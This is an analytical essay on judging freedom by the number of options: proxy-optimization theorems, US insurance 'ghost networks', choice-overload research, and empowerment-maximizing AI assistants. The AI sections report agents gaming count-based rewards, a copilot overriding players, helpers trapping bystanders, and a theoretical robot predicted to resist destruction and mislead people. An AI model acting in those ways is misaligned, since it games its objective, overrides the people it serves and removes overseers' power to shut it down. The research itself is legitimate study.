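The number of options on a patient's list is one attribute, and their quality is another. A count measures only the first. Because effort is limited and improving quality takes effort, the manager in our example opens 100 clinics of the lowest quality available, as the first theorem predicts.

The theorem fits imperfectly because it assumes quantities that vary smoothly, while options come in whole numbers. A manager might therefore have a little effort left over for quality. Someone who accepts Gustafsson's insignificance condition would also deny that more options always make things better. This matters less because, as Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, the first theorem requires only that the proxy rise with each attribute it includes. A capped count stops rising at the cap, so the theorem no longer applies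 once the count reaches it.

The theorem also shows that padding becomes harmful when the manager can remove a good option to pay for it. Suppose the town already has a good hospital that costs 20 units a year to run. Closing it would pay for 20 clinics or 200 copies, so a manager who maximizes the count will close it. If the manager had to keep the hospital open, patients could ignore the new entries and go on using it.

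The second theorem's disaster is harder to reach from here, because a patient can usually refuse a bad clinic and be no worse off than with no care at all. Having no care may be bad enough for someone who needs an operation, but being able to refuse limits the loss.

Neth makes this objection in general terms. In his example, happiness x and beauty y are equally valuable, neither can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. Someone who maximizes happiness alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers total value from 6 if they started at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 if they started at (2, 2). The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimizing the proxy will make things worse. Neth also objects that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

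Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*. It holds when some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

Actual Balance is plausible in a town that already has a good hospital, since replacing it with 100 poor clinics would be a bad exchange. It may fail in a town with only a first-aid post, where even poor clinics are an improvement. A count is therefore a more dangerous target where people already have something worth losing. In Neth's own example, which resembles padding by near-duplicates, an academic department that maximizes its number of publications ends up flooding journals with variations of the same paper. But these results concern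 the long run, and Neth says we can't tell how soon the harm will come without further assumptions about how the optimizer works.

### When the objective leaves nothing out

A weighted count includes quality, but an optimizer may still be able to raise it by sacrificing quality for quantity. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to proxies that include every attribute but trade them off wrongly. In its example, a restaurant's AI system has an objective that rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some of the possible objectives are still highest when the system serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction completely.

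The general result concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. When the possible states are bounded, optimizing some proxy of this kind will lower value to a given level or below if and only if some state on the frontier has a value that low. In our example, five hospitals and 100 clinics are both on the frontier, because the first plan has more quality and the second has more options. The manager chooses the second plan whenever a clinic's weight is above 0.5.

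Cross and colleagues also show that in a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, one wrongly scored state can be enough to make a strong optimizer choose badly. For example, with three hospitals there are seven possible option sets. If an assessor scores six correctly but gives the top score to the worst set, a strong optimizer will choose that set. These results show that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that they don't show how likely anyone is to end up with one.

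According to results summarized in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, optimizing a score stays useful if extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme values of the gap between score and goal. If extreme gaps are more common, the highest scores increasingly come from large gaps rather than from high values of the goal. Our hospital list resembles the second case, because the manager can add only five real hospitals but a thousand copies.

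Earlier studies assumed that the gap was unrelated to the goal. That is unlikely here, since a manager who has built few hospitals has the most reason to pad the list. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption and find that the kind of effect stays the same when extremes of both goal and gap are rare. They also give an example in which only extremes of the goal are rare and the score is over-optimized.

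### Accepting that the padded set is freer

A defender of counting can accept the manager's score. Perhaps a patient with 100 clinics does have more freedom than one with five hospitals, and the mistake was to maximize freedom and ignore health. This fits the ten-country survey, in which most respondents thought a very bad hospital added freedom but only a quarter thought it made the plan better. It also fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's diagnosis that the objective left something out.

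The reply works for poor clinics but not for copies, since a defender of counting doesn't believe that a new name creates a new option. It also leaves us to decide how much freedom is worth. Suppose each hospital adds 10 points of health, clinics add none, and every listed option adds v points for freedom. With 20 units, the manager can get 10 + v points from a hospital or 20v from clinics, so clinics score higher if v is above about 0.53. If copies are counted as options, the same 20 units yield 200v points, and copies score higher than a hospital if v is above about 0.05. Failing to detect copies therefore cuts the value we can safely give to freedom by a factor of about ten.

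Even a small reward for having options can misdirect an agent if options matter mainly for what they lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an agent that must pass through a penalized intermediate stage to reach a valuable goal, then wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the agent loses 1 point at the intermediate stage, gains 1,000 at the goal and waits 100 steps on average. A full round then takes about 102 steps and earns almost 10 points per step on average.

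Now suppose the objective mistakenly gives 50 points for each step at the intermediate stage. Completing the rounds scores only about 10 points per step, so the agent stays at the intermediate stage forever. The true result is a loss of 1 point per step, the worst possible. Similarly, an adviser who earned points for every career open to a student might keep the student collecting qualifications and never recommend a job.

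### Quality floors and caps

A *quality floor* counts an option only if it meets a minimum standard. If the floor is a weight of 5, the poor clinics no longer count, and neither does a hospital without surgeons. But if a hospital that just meets the standard costs 8 units, the manager will build twelve of those and nothing better. A floor also doesn't stop copying, because each of 800 copies of a good hospital meets the standard as well as the original does. And options just below the floor add nothing to the score, so the manager can close a village's only clinic if its weight is 4, even if the villagers have nowhere else to go.

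Caps limit copying but not poor quality, so floors and caps work better together. Suppose at most three options count, each with a weight of at least 10, and an auditor removes copies. The manager then builds three good hospitals for 60 units and has no reason to add anything else. This instruction probably comes closest, of all those in the example, to what the government wanted.

A floor succeeds because the government has already decided what counts as good, what counts as different and how many options are enough. Someone with an unusual illness might need a fourth hospital, and the score gives the manager no reason to build it. Carter's worry about circularity also applies, because a floor lets the government count only the options it approves of.

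### Limiting the optimizer

The remaining replies keep the measure and limit how hard anyone pursues it. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose a manager has 1,000 plans, and the 10 with the highest scores rely on copying. If no others do, choosing at random from the top 100 gives only a 10% chance of picking a plan that relies on copying. If all of the top 100 rely on copying, the chance rises to 100%. The method therefore helps when cheating is rare among the plans considered, but easy tricks like renaming may not be rare.

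The model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also supports limiting capability, since simple or random behavior is safe in it, but someone has to find the right limit. The paper contrasts objectives based on outcomes with objectives based directly on actions. A rule against listing the same building twice is based on the manager's action, regardless of how that action affects the score. Such a rule prevents the tricks its writers foresee, but the manager may find others.

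Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest restricting side effects. If the robot must leave every attribute outside the proxy as it is, and the proxy matches the person's values for the attributes it includes, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. For our manager, this would mean adding options without closing or neglecting the existing hospital. They also suggest changing the proxy as circumstances change. They prove that the process reaches the best possible state if both safeguards are in place and the proxy always includes the attributes that matter most and least at the margin. Neth objects that this requires us to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and if we could do that, we would hardly need a proxy.

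Neth's more modest suggestion is "chill optimization", in which we pursue the best proxy we have, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better proxy. This requires us to notice the decline and still be able to stop, but not to measure everything. Neth thinks this is plausible for public policy, though it may bring no improvement, since things may get worse immediately.

Asking people whether their lives are getting worse should work reasonably well against fake hospitals, because patients who travel to one will complain. It is much less reliable against preference change. If we ask Bob after the ban, he may honestly say that he would rather be a farmer. To notice the loss, we would need a record of what he wanted before the ban, or a comparison with people who can still study medicine.

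## Markets in which choice was judged by the number of options

The provider directories that American health insurers publish are the closest real counterpart to our manager's list of hospitals, because an insurer has to satisfy a regulator that it has enough providers. Complaints ought to expose a fake hospital quickly, but they have worked much less well against these directories, which can list people for years after they have retired or moved away. Most sellers that offer many options aren't graded on the number, so a shop that stocks many similar jams isn't gaming a measure of choice, whether it annoys its customers or delights them.

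### Directories that list absent providers

More than half of the people in Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people, are in private plans through Medicare Advantage. Private plans also cover more than 83 million people in Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. Many of these plans pay only for care from providers in their network, so the plan's provider directory is in effect the patient's option set.

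Regulators set *network adequacy* standards for the plans, such as a minimum number of providers per member or a maximum travel time. HHS OIG's *Many Medicare Advantage and Medicaid Managed Care Plans Have Limited Behavioral Health Provider Networks* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, points out that regulators typically check compliance against data on the providers that plans list. A plan with a *ghost network*, one full of providers who shouldn't be listed, may therefore look adequate.

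The inspector general's staff examined 60 plans, four from Medicare Advantage and two from Medicaid in each of ten counties. They compared each plan's list of psychiatrists, psychologists and clinical social workers with records of the care its members received, and called a provider inactive if the records for 2023 showed no services to those members. On average, 55% of the providers on a Medicare Advantage list were inactive, as were 28% of those on a Medicaid list. In one plan, 353 out of 356 were inactive. The averages leave out eight plans that had no providers of these kinds in the county.

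An inactive provider may be a real option rather than padding, since a plan with few members may list a willing therapist whom none of them needs. The staff therefore surveyed a random sample of inactive providers and concluded that 72% should not have been on the list. Of the whole sample, 46% did not work at any address the plan gave, 21% did not accept the plan's patients, and 5% had administrative jobs and saw no patients. If the same share of inactive providers were wrongly listed in the average Medicare Advantage plan, about 40% of all the names on its list would not belong there. One retired provider appeared at 19 different practice addresses, which is splitting as well as padding.

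Earlier checks found much the same. In a 2014 study of dermatologists in some Medicare Advantage plans, researchers phoned the offices posing as patients. Only 26.6% of the listings were unique, accepted the patient's insurance and offered an appointment, as O'Reilly reported for the American Medical Association. In 2018, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, found that 52% of the provider locations in Medicare Advantage directories were inaccurate, according to the Medicare Rights Center. In 2023, Senate Finance Committee staff called 120 mental health listings from 12 plans and could make an appointment only 18% of the time. These checks defined failure differently, so the percentages don't show whether directories are getting better or worse.

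It is harder to establish that insurers padded their lists on purpose. The inspector general did not test whether any plan met its standard only by counting absent providers. A minimum standard also gives an insurer no reason to list more names than the minimum, so it can't easily explain a list of 356 unless the minimum was very high. Neglect would explain many of the stale entries, but the standard gives insurers no reason to correct it, because deleting a name takes work and can only bring the plan closer to failing. An optimizer can therefore keep its count high without inventing worthless options, by leaving options on the list after they become worthless. Accurate lists are possible, since in another plan only 24 of 272 providers were inactive.

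Penalties are a weak deterrent. The inspector general describes sanctions for breaking program requirements as relatively rare. When the New York attorney general did penalize an insurer, MVP Health Care, for its inaccurate mental health directory, the penalty was $250,000, according to the law firm Rivkin Radler's *OIG Report Exposes "Ghost Networks" Across U.S.*

Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans still have to meet network adequacy standards in 2026, and some newer rules cover waiting times, which are harder to fake. CMS has set the maximum wait for a routine behavioral health appointment at 30 business days in Medicare Advantage and 10 in Medicaid. States must also use secret shoppers to check Medicaid waiting times and provider directories, but those surveys will not start before mid-2028.

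CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2027 Final Rule* (2026), which took effect on July 20, loosened requirements for state-run exchanges, where people buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act. These exchanges no longer need limits on patients' travel to providers that are at least as strict as the federal ones. States must still ensure that each plan offers a sufficient choice of providers, and CMS argues that states know local conditions better.

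### How different two plans have to be

An insurer can also lengthen a menu with plans that barely differ. In 2010 CMS began to require a "meaningful difference" between the Medicare Advantage plans that one company offered in the same county, so that people could tell them apart. The test compared members' expected out-of-pocket costs under each plan, and in its early years a gap of $20 a month was enough. Like Pattanaik and Xu's method of grouping similar options, the test has the weakness of relying on a sharp cutoff. A company with two plans $15 apart could pass the test by raising a copayment until the gap reached $20.

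CMS had come to share this worry by 2017, when it proposed dropping the requirement. It argued that companies might change benefits just to create the required gap, even if their plans already differed in ways the test missed. CMS (2018) abolished the requirement for Medicare Advantage from 2019, calling it one of several "unnecessary limits" on the variety of plans, and has not restored it. For stand-alone drug plans, the agency stopped comparing a company's enhanced plans with each other but kept the comparison between basic and enhanced plans.

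The requirement was meant to stop companies from offering nearly identical plans. No official score rewarded companies for offering such plans, but they had commercial reasons to do so, such as taking up more of the list that shoppers see. A pair of nearly identical plans in the same county is therefore not evidence that anyone gamed a count.

HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, had a stricter rule. Under the Biden administration, insurers had to offer *standardized plans*, whose deductibles and other cost-sharing terms the government set, and could add only a limited number of their own designs. Fierce Healthcare reports that this was meant to make shopping easier. According to the consultancy Wakely (2026), the limit was two non-standard plans for each combination of network type, metal level (a grade such as bronze or gold for how much of the cost a plan covers) and inclusion of dental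 or vision benefits. An insurer with two network types and four metal levels, each with and without dental benefits, could still sell 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 32 non-standard plans. Limiting the number of options raises the same problem as measuring freedom by that number, which is how to decide what counts as a separate option.

The 2026 rule abolishes both the limit and the duty to offer standardized plans. CMS gives several reasons, including less regulatory burden, more room for innovation and an increase in "the degree of consumer choice". In giving the last reason, CMS equates more plans with more choice, as the cardinality rule does. But CMS has set no target for the number of plans and pays nobody to raise it, so the appearance of many near-duplicate plans would show only that the agency had relied on a poor indicator, not that anyone had gamed it.

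Some of the additional plans may be real improvements. The old rule had an exceptions process for plans designed for people with chronic and high-cost conditions, and insurers can now offer such plans without requesting an exception. The change applies to coverage for 2027, so it is too early to tell how it will affect what people buy.

### Plans that cost more whatever happens

Padding looks harmless if people can ignore the bad options. Research on the health plans that American employers offer suggests that many people don't.

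Suppose two plans differ only in the premium and the deductible, the amount a member pays for care before the insurance starts to pay. The first has a premium of $2,400 a year and a deductible of $500. The second has a premium of $1,700 and a deductible of $1,000. A member who needs no care saves $700 by taking the second plan. A member with a serious illness pays $2,900 under the first plan and $2,700 under the second, ignoring any costs beyond the deductible. The first plan is a dominated option, since it costs at least $200 more however ill the member is.

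*Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) studied 23,894 employees of a large US firm that offered 48 health plans. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how they divided costs between the employee and the insurer. Nearly every plan with a lower deductible was dominated, meaning that an otherwise identical plan with a high deductible was cheaper in every circumstance. Most employees chose a dominated plan, and on average the mistake cost them the equivalent of 24% of their premiums. Low-income employees were more likely to make this mistake, and most employees did not switch to a better plan the following year.

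No attitude to risk can justify these choices, because the dominated plan costs more in good years and bad ones. Some employees may have chosen it to spread the cost over monthly premiums, because they would have struggled to find $1,000 at short notice. But Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor also ran experiments with hypothetical plans, and concluded that the main cause was a poor understanding of how insurance works, rather than an informed wish to avoid high deductibles or the length or complexity of the menu. Shortening the menu would therefore not have been enough unless the firm had removed the dominated plans.

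Liu and Sydnor's *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans* uses a national survey of employers to examine firms that offered both a high-deductible and a lower-deductible plan. It estimates that the high-deductible plan financially dominated the other at roughly half of these firms. This can happen even if no employer adds a bad plan to lengthen the menu. If healthier employees tend to choose the high deductible, that plan costs less to insure, and its premium can fall until the other plan is no longer worth buying.

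Neither study is about gaming, because no employer had to reach a target number of plans, but both show how padding could harm the people choosing. The indirect utility rule scores the firm's 48 plans the same as the best plan alone, although most employees ended up with a worse one. Likewise, our manager's patients could ignore 100 poor clinics only if they could tell which ones were poor.

### Whether long menus put people off

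A long menu might also do harm even when every option is good. Psychologists call this *choice overload*. In the best-known experiment, which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, a tasting table at a grocery store offered shoppers either 6 jams or 24. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who stopped bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. A later attempt to repeat the result in a German supermarket found no such effect.

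*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons of small and large menus from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small menus had 7 options on average and the large ones 34. Most experiments measured how satisfied people were with their choice or whether they chose anything at all. A positive effect meant that people did worse with the larger menu. The mean effect was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, so the size of the menu made almost no difference on average.

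The effects behind that average varied widely. The jam experiment had an effect of 0.77, while others had large effects in the opposite direction. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the spread. Experts and people who already knew what they liked did better with more options. Published studies reported more overload than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals favored striking results. Within the range tested, there was no linear relationship between the size of the large menu and the amount of overload.

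Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analyzed 99 results from 7,202 participants and reached a less skeptical conclusion about choice overload. Overload depended on four conditions: how hard the options are to compare, how difficult the task is (because of time pressure, for example), how unsure people are of their preferences, and whether they are deciding or just browsing. Once these conditions were taken into account, the overall effect was significant.

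The two findings are compatible, because harm under some conditions and benefits under others can average out to zero. McShane and Böckenholt (2017) support this reading in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*. Their statistical model accounts for correlations among results from the same paper or the same participants, and they found that overload varies substantially with the four conditions and with the outcome measured.

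Padding a menu may do most harm when no option clearly stands out. Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that choosing stays easy, however long the menu, if one option is obviously better than the rest. A hundred clinics without surgeons should therefore cause little overload if the list also includes a good hospital and patients know which is which. A hundred clinics that differ slightly in price, distance and waiting time could be much more tiring to choose between, although each might suit somebody.

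Longer menus can also help. *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025) reports experiments on charitable giving in which offering more charities increased donations and left donors more satisfied. The paper describes the problem in that setting as too little choice.

Sellers may have commercial reasons to offer a long menu even when it puts some customers off. *Choice Frictions in Large Assortments* examines an online food delivery platform and finds that expanding the selection brought in new customers but made consumers order less often. A company trying to grow quickly might accept that trade-off, but the benefit probably shrinks as the menu gets longer. The Academy of Marketing Science's *What Drives Perceived Variety* summarizes a 2025 meta-analysis by Victor Mejía, who found that each added product contributes less to the variety people perceive. Shoppers easily notice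 an increase from 5 products to 10, but not one from 150 to 160.

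## AI systems designed to widen people's choices

Some AI researchers reward agents for increasing the number of options a person has. Such an agent can help people without knowing what they want, but it learns to do whatever raises the measured number of options, even if that doesn't help them.

### Empowerment as a count of reachable states

Most of this work starts from *empowerment*, which *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed as a general-purpose goal for animals and robots. One inspiration was the board game Othello, where players should, other things being equal, keep as many moves available as they can. Empowerment measures how far an agent's actions determine what it will sense later. It doesn't just count actions, because an agent with a hundred possible actions controls nothing if they all have the same result.

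Let A be a sequence of n actions and S the state that the agent senses afterward. H(S) is the entropy of S, meaning our uncertainty about it in bits, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions. Then

empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S|A)],

where the maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions, including at random. Engineers call this quantity *channel capacity* and use it to say how many bits a line can carry from a sender to a receiver. Here the agent sends by acting and receives by sensing.

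In a deterministic world, the agent's actions determine the state it ends up in, so H(S|A) is zero. H(S) is largest when the agent is equally likely to end up in each of the N states it can reach, and it then equals log₂ N. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of reachable states, and it ranks situations just as the cardinality rule would if each reachable state were an option. Noise lowers empowerment. A two-way switch that always works gives 1 bit, but one that does the opposite of what the agent chose a tenth of the time gives only 0.53 bits.

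On an endless grid, an agent that can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. For five steps that is 61 cells, or 5.93 bits of empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues put a box in one of the cells. A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers a nearby agent's empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits. The agent can still reach only 61 cells, but the measure now also counts where the box ends up, which makes about 221 combinations.

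The increase doesn't depend on whether the agent has any use for the box. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv accept this consequence in a companion paper, *Empowerment*. Suppose an animal living in the dark can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Evolution that maximized empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

Duplicate options add nothing to empowerment if the agent can't sense a difference between them. If the agent can push a box but not sense it, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere. But someone has to decide what the state includes. The county hospital's two entrances count as one option if the state records only which building the patient is in, and as two if it also records the door.

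### Helpers that clear a path

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment instead of their own. In one test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. To score a situation, it sampled 1,000 possible paths and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states.

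With four blocks around a person in the middle of the grid, this assistant succeeded in all 100 trials, and the person took 4.8 steps on average. A second assistant tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. When one of its two candidate goals was right, it also always succeeded, and the person needed only 2.57 steps. But it succeeded in 50% of trials when any cell could be the goal, and in 55% when neither candidate was right. It sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside it indefinitely.

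Du and colleagues also ran a study in which 20 people played a spacecraft-landing video game with help from an automatic copilot. Distinct positions are hard to count when a craft can be anywhere, so the copilot's reward included the variance of the craft's final positions over ten random simulated flights. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the extra reward. They also said that the copilot with the extra reward made parts of the task easier. But when that reward was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering, so it could not land.

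Variance is an imperfect substitute for counting options because it can be higher when fewer outcomes are possible. On our thermostat scale, ending up at either 0 or 30 °C with equal probability has a variance of 225, while ending up at any whole number of degrees from 0 to 30, all equally likely, has a variance of only 80. A copilot rewarded for variance could therefore prefer two extreme outcomes to a full range. Measures based on the greatest distance have the same fault.

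In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) used a more direct count. They trained a helper to maximize the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach within n steps, and every leader was simulated. They also tried entropy-based versions that account for how likely each state is.

In one test the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to stand there when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the leader's later choices. In another test the apple lay at the closed end of a corridor, and the leader could reach it without help. When the helper looked only a short way ahead but gave high weight to later choices, it blocked the entrance, because the leader would have few places to go inside the corridor. Similarly,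 a shortsighted helper might keep a patient out of an operating room because the patient would have few options for a while there.

A longer horizon fixed this helper's fault, but it doesn't work for every method. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the method from *AvE* in the same corridor. With a horizon of 1 step, the assistant left the leader alone, but with a horizon of 3 or 12 steps, it blocked the way. They suspect that the method's score partly reflects the assistant's own empowerment.

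In two harder games, the helpers used a simpler score, the entropy of the leader's next move. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In the other, a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward did.

This score rises when the leader has no clear preference, a weakness that the games don't explore. A leader who takes the better of two exits nine times out of ten scores 0.47 bits, while a leader who is equally drawn to both scores 1 bit. A helper could therefore raise the score by making the better exit worse.

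### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

In 2025, Ellis and colleagues trained assistants to suggest code that a programmer can accept or reject. Their method cuts a finished program at a random point and, rather than counting options, uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation is. It then picks the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write that stretch and stop.

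In the study with human programmers, the threshold was 1/16. If every *token* (a word or part of a word) has a probability of 0.9, the stretch can be 26 tokens long. A token with a probability of 0.05 ends it at once. The reasoning is that predictable text reveals little about what the programmer has decided, so writing it gives the programmer little control over the result. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and leave the decisions to the programmer.

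In simulations, the method raised the share of problems solved by an average of 192% over a conventionally trained assistant. Eighteen people then tried the new assistant and a standard one for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would rather use the new one. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the standard one, and deleted less of what they accepted. About 61% found its suggestions more relevant, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most participants preferred the new assistant, but the evidence that it helps people solve more problems comes from simulated programmers.

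Unpredictability is also an imperfect guide to importance, since a variable's name may be hard to predict but matter little, and a serious mistake may appear in a predictable line. The study provides little evidence about gaming because the assistant learns to reproduce selected text and never searches for new ways to raise a score.

### Helping one person at another's expense

All these assistants were designed to help a single person or agent. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, and trained an assistant to maximize its user's empowerment. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than it would with an assistant that acted at random. All the agents were simulated.

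The table gives the percentage of layouts in which this happened. For comparison, it includes an assistant that inferred the user's goal.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

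An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes moved onto a bystander's goal and stayed there. One that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage and stood in it. One that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing the bystander did not benefit the user.

The power to freeze the bystander mattered much more for the assistant that inferred goals than for the one that maximized empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment-maximizing assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

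One remedy is to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original objective had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user achieved significantly fewer goals.

### How close the experiments come to testing padding

None of these experiments directly tested whether an assistant would pad the option set with worthless options if it could. The assistants could open doors, move boxes, get out of the way or finish a line of code, but they couldn't create worthless options in large numbers.

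The nearest case is a small experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues with three resources and two simulated consumers, who each disliked one resource. In every round, a helper received one unit of each resource and decided which consumer got it, without knowing what either consumer liked. On average, 34% of the consumers' attempts to use a resource failed when the helper assigned the units at random, compared with 7% to 8% when it maximized the consumers' choice. A helper trained to prevent failures did about as well.

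The helper's score depended on how many states the consumers actually reached, so it had no reason to hand out disliked resources that they would never use. Scoring this way prevents worthless options from raising the score, but it also excludes every other option that a person would never take.

A direct test would let an assistant create options of different quality at different costs, and compare the score with how well people did.

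### Counting goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham offer the most developed proposal. They object that channel capacity has no clear connection to what people can achieve, and they base their objective on goals instead. A *goal* is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in, and C is the person's capability of attaining it. C is 1 if the world is already in one of those states. Otherwise, it is the average value of C one step later, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in two steps has C = 0.81.

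The person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over every possible goal.

The measure raises the person's probability of attaining each goal to the power ζ (zeta), adds the results, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. It equals log₂ k when the person can attain any of k goals immediately and with certainty. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favors reliable options. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses that have four possible results in all. If ζ = 2, the sum for the certain outcomes is 2, so the person has 1 bit of power. The sum for the coin tosses is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so the person has 0 bits.

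The formula follows from seven axioms, three of which resemble the axioms behind the cardinality rule. *Neutrality*, which serves the same purpose as the no-choice axiom, requires that power depend only on how many goals have each value of C, not on which goals they are. Another axiom, which resembles strict monotonicity, requires that power rise whenever any C rises. A third is a version of independence. As these similarities suggest, the result is a count when every goal is either certain or impossible. Under the other four axioms, unreachable goals don't matter, reliability is better, delaying everything equally doesn't change the ranking, and power over two unrelated matters adds up.

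Heitzig and Potham also combine different people's power in a way that protects those who have least:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over every person.

If ξ (xi) is 1, two people with 1 bit each have a combined power P of 0. If one of them loses that bit, P is negative however much the other gains. This would discourage a robot from trapping a bystander to help its user, if the robot's model includes the bystander. Another formula combines P across time and uncertain futures, again favoring steady and reliable power.

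### The best length for a menu

According to Heitzig and Potham, a robot that maximized plain empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. Their own robot would stop at some point because it expects people to make mistakes. Suppose a menu has k options, each the only way to attain one goal. A person who wants a particular option picks it with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

where β measures how accurately the person chooses. With β = 2, the person picks the right option 88% of the time from a menu of two, but only 60% of the time from a menu of six.

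Each of the k goals then has C = p, so I = log₂ (k p^ζ). To find the best k, we can maximize ln k − ζ ln(e^β + k − 1). Its slope is zero when 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), so

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

For ζ = 2, the best menu has about 6 options if β = 2 and about 19 if β = 3. The table shows how power rises and then falls.

| Options on the menu | Power in bits, β = 2 | Power in bits, β = 3 | Power in bits, no mistakes |
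|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 1.94 | 2.58 |
| 19 | 0.69 | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | −1.05 | 1.51 | 6.64 |

The limit depends on both human error and the preference for reliability. If people never made mistakes, or if ζ were 1, a longer menu would always score higher. With ζ = 2, a person using the best menu still gets the wrong option 40% of the time in the first case and 47% in the second. Many people would prefer a shorter menu they could use more reliably.

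The formula also assumes that all unwanted options are equally tempting, so a patient would be as likely to mistakenly pick a clinic without surgeons as a second good hospital. In real menus, some unwanted options are more tempting than others, and studies of choice overload found almost no average effect of menu size.

Accounting for mistakes would also make the robot ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and γ is 0.99 per step. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, C is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once, and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks twice.

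Heitzig and Potham also predict that the robot would usually let people pause it but would often prevent them from destroying it, because people would then permanently lose its help. They think it might mislead people about each other's behavior if false beliefs helped them attain more goals. The paper is theoretical, and they leave empirical tests to later work.

### Whether the limit prevents padding

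The formula stops a robot from listing 1,000 copies of a first-aid post on one menu because the score, unlike a capped count, falls once the menu is too long. But the formula doesn't specify which options to include.

The manager described earlier has 100 units of effort, and can build good hospitals for 20 units each or poor clinics for 1. If being treated at each place is a separate goal, with β = 2 and ζ = 2, five hospitals give a patient 1.07 bits of power and six clinics give 1.09. The robot would therefore prefer the clinics, which take 6 units of effort instead of 100. Four hospitals and two clinics would score the same as six clinics, and under neutrality the robot has no reason to prefer either. When a menu is too long, the robot has as much reason to drop a good hospital as a bad clinic.

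The limit also applies only to a single menu. Power over unrelated matters adds up, so the robot can ask many small questions instead. The ten two-way choices that turned one hospital into 1,024 options give −4.2 bits as a single menu, but as ten separate questions, each with an 88% chance of the right answer, they give 10 × 0.63 = 6.3 bits, far more than the best single menu. This assumes that the patient answers all the questions at once and doesn't get tired or careless. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the situation, so a robot that modeled fatigue would eventually stop asking. Until then, asking which door to use adds as much power as asking whether to have the operation.

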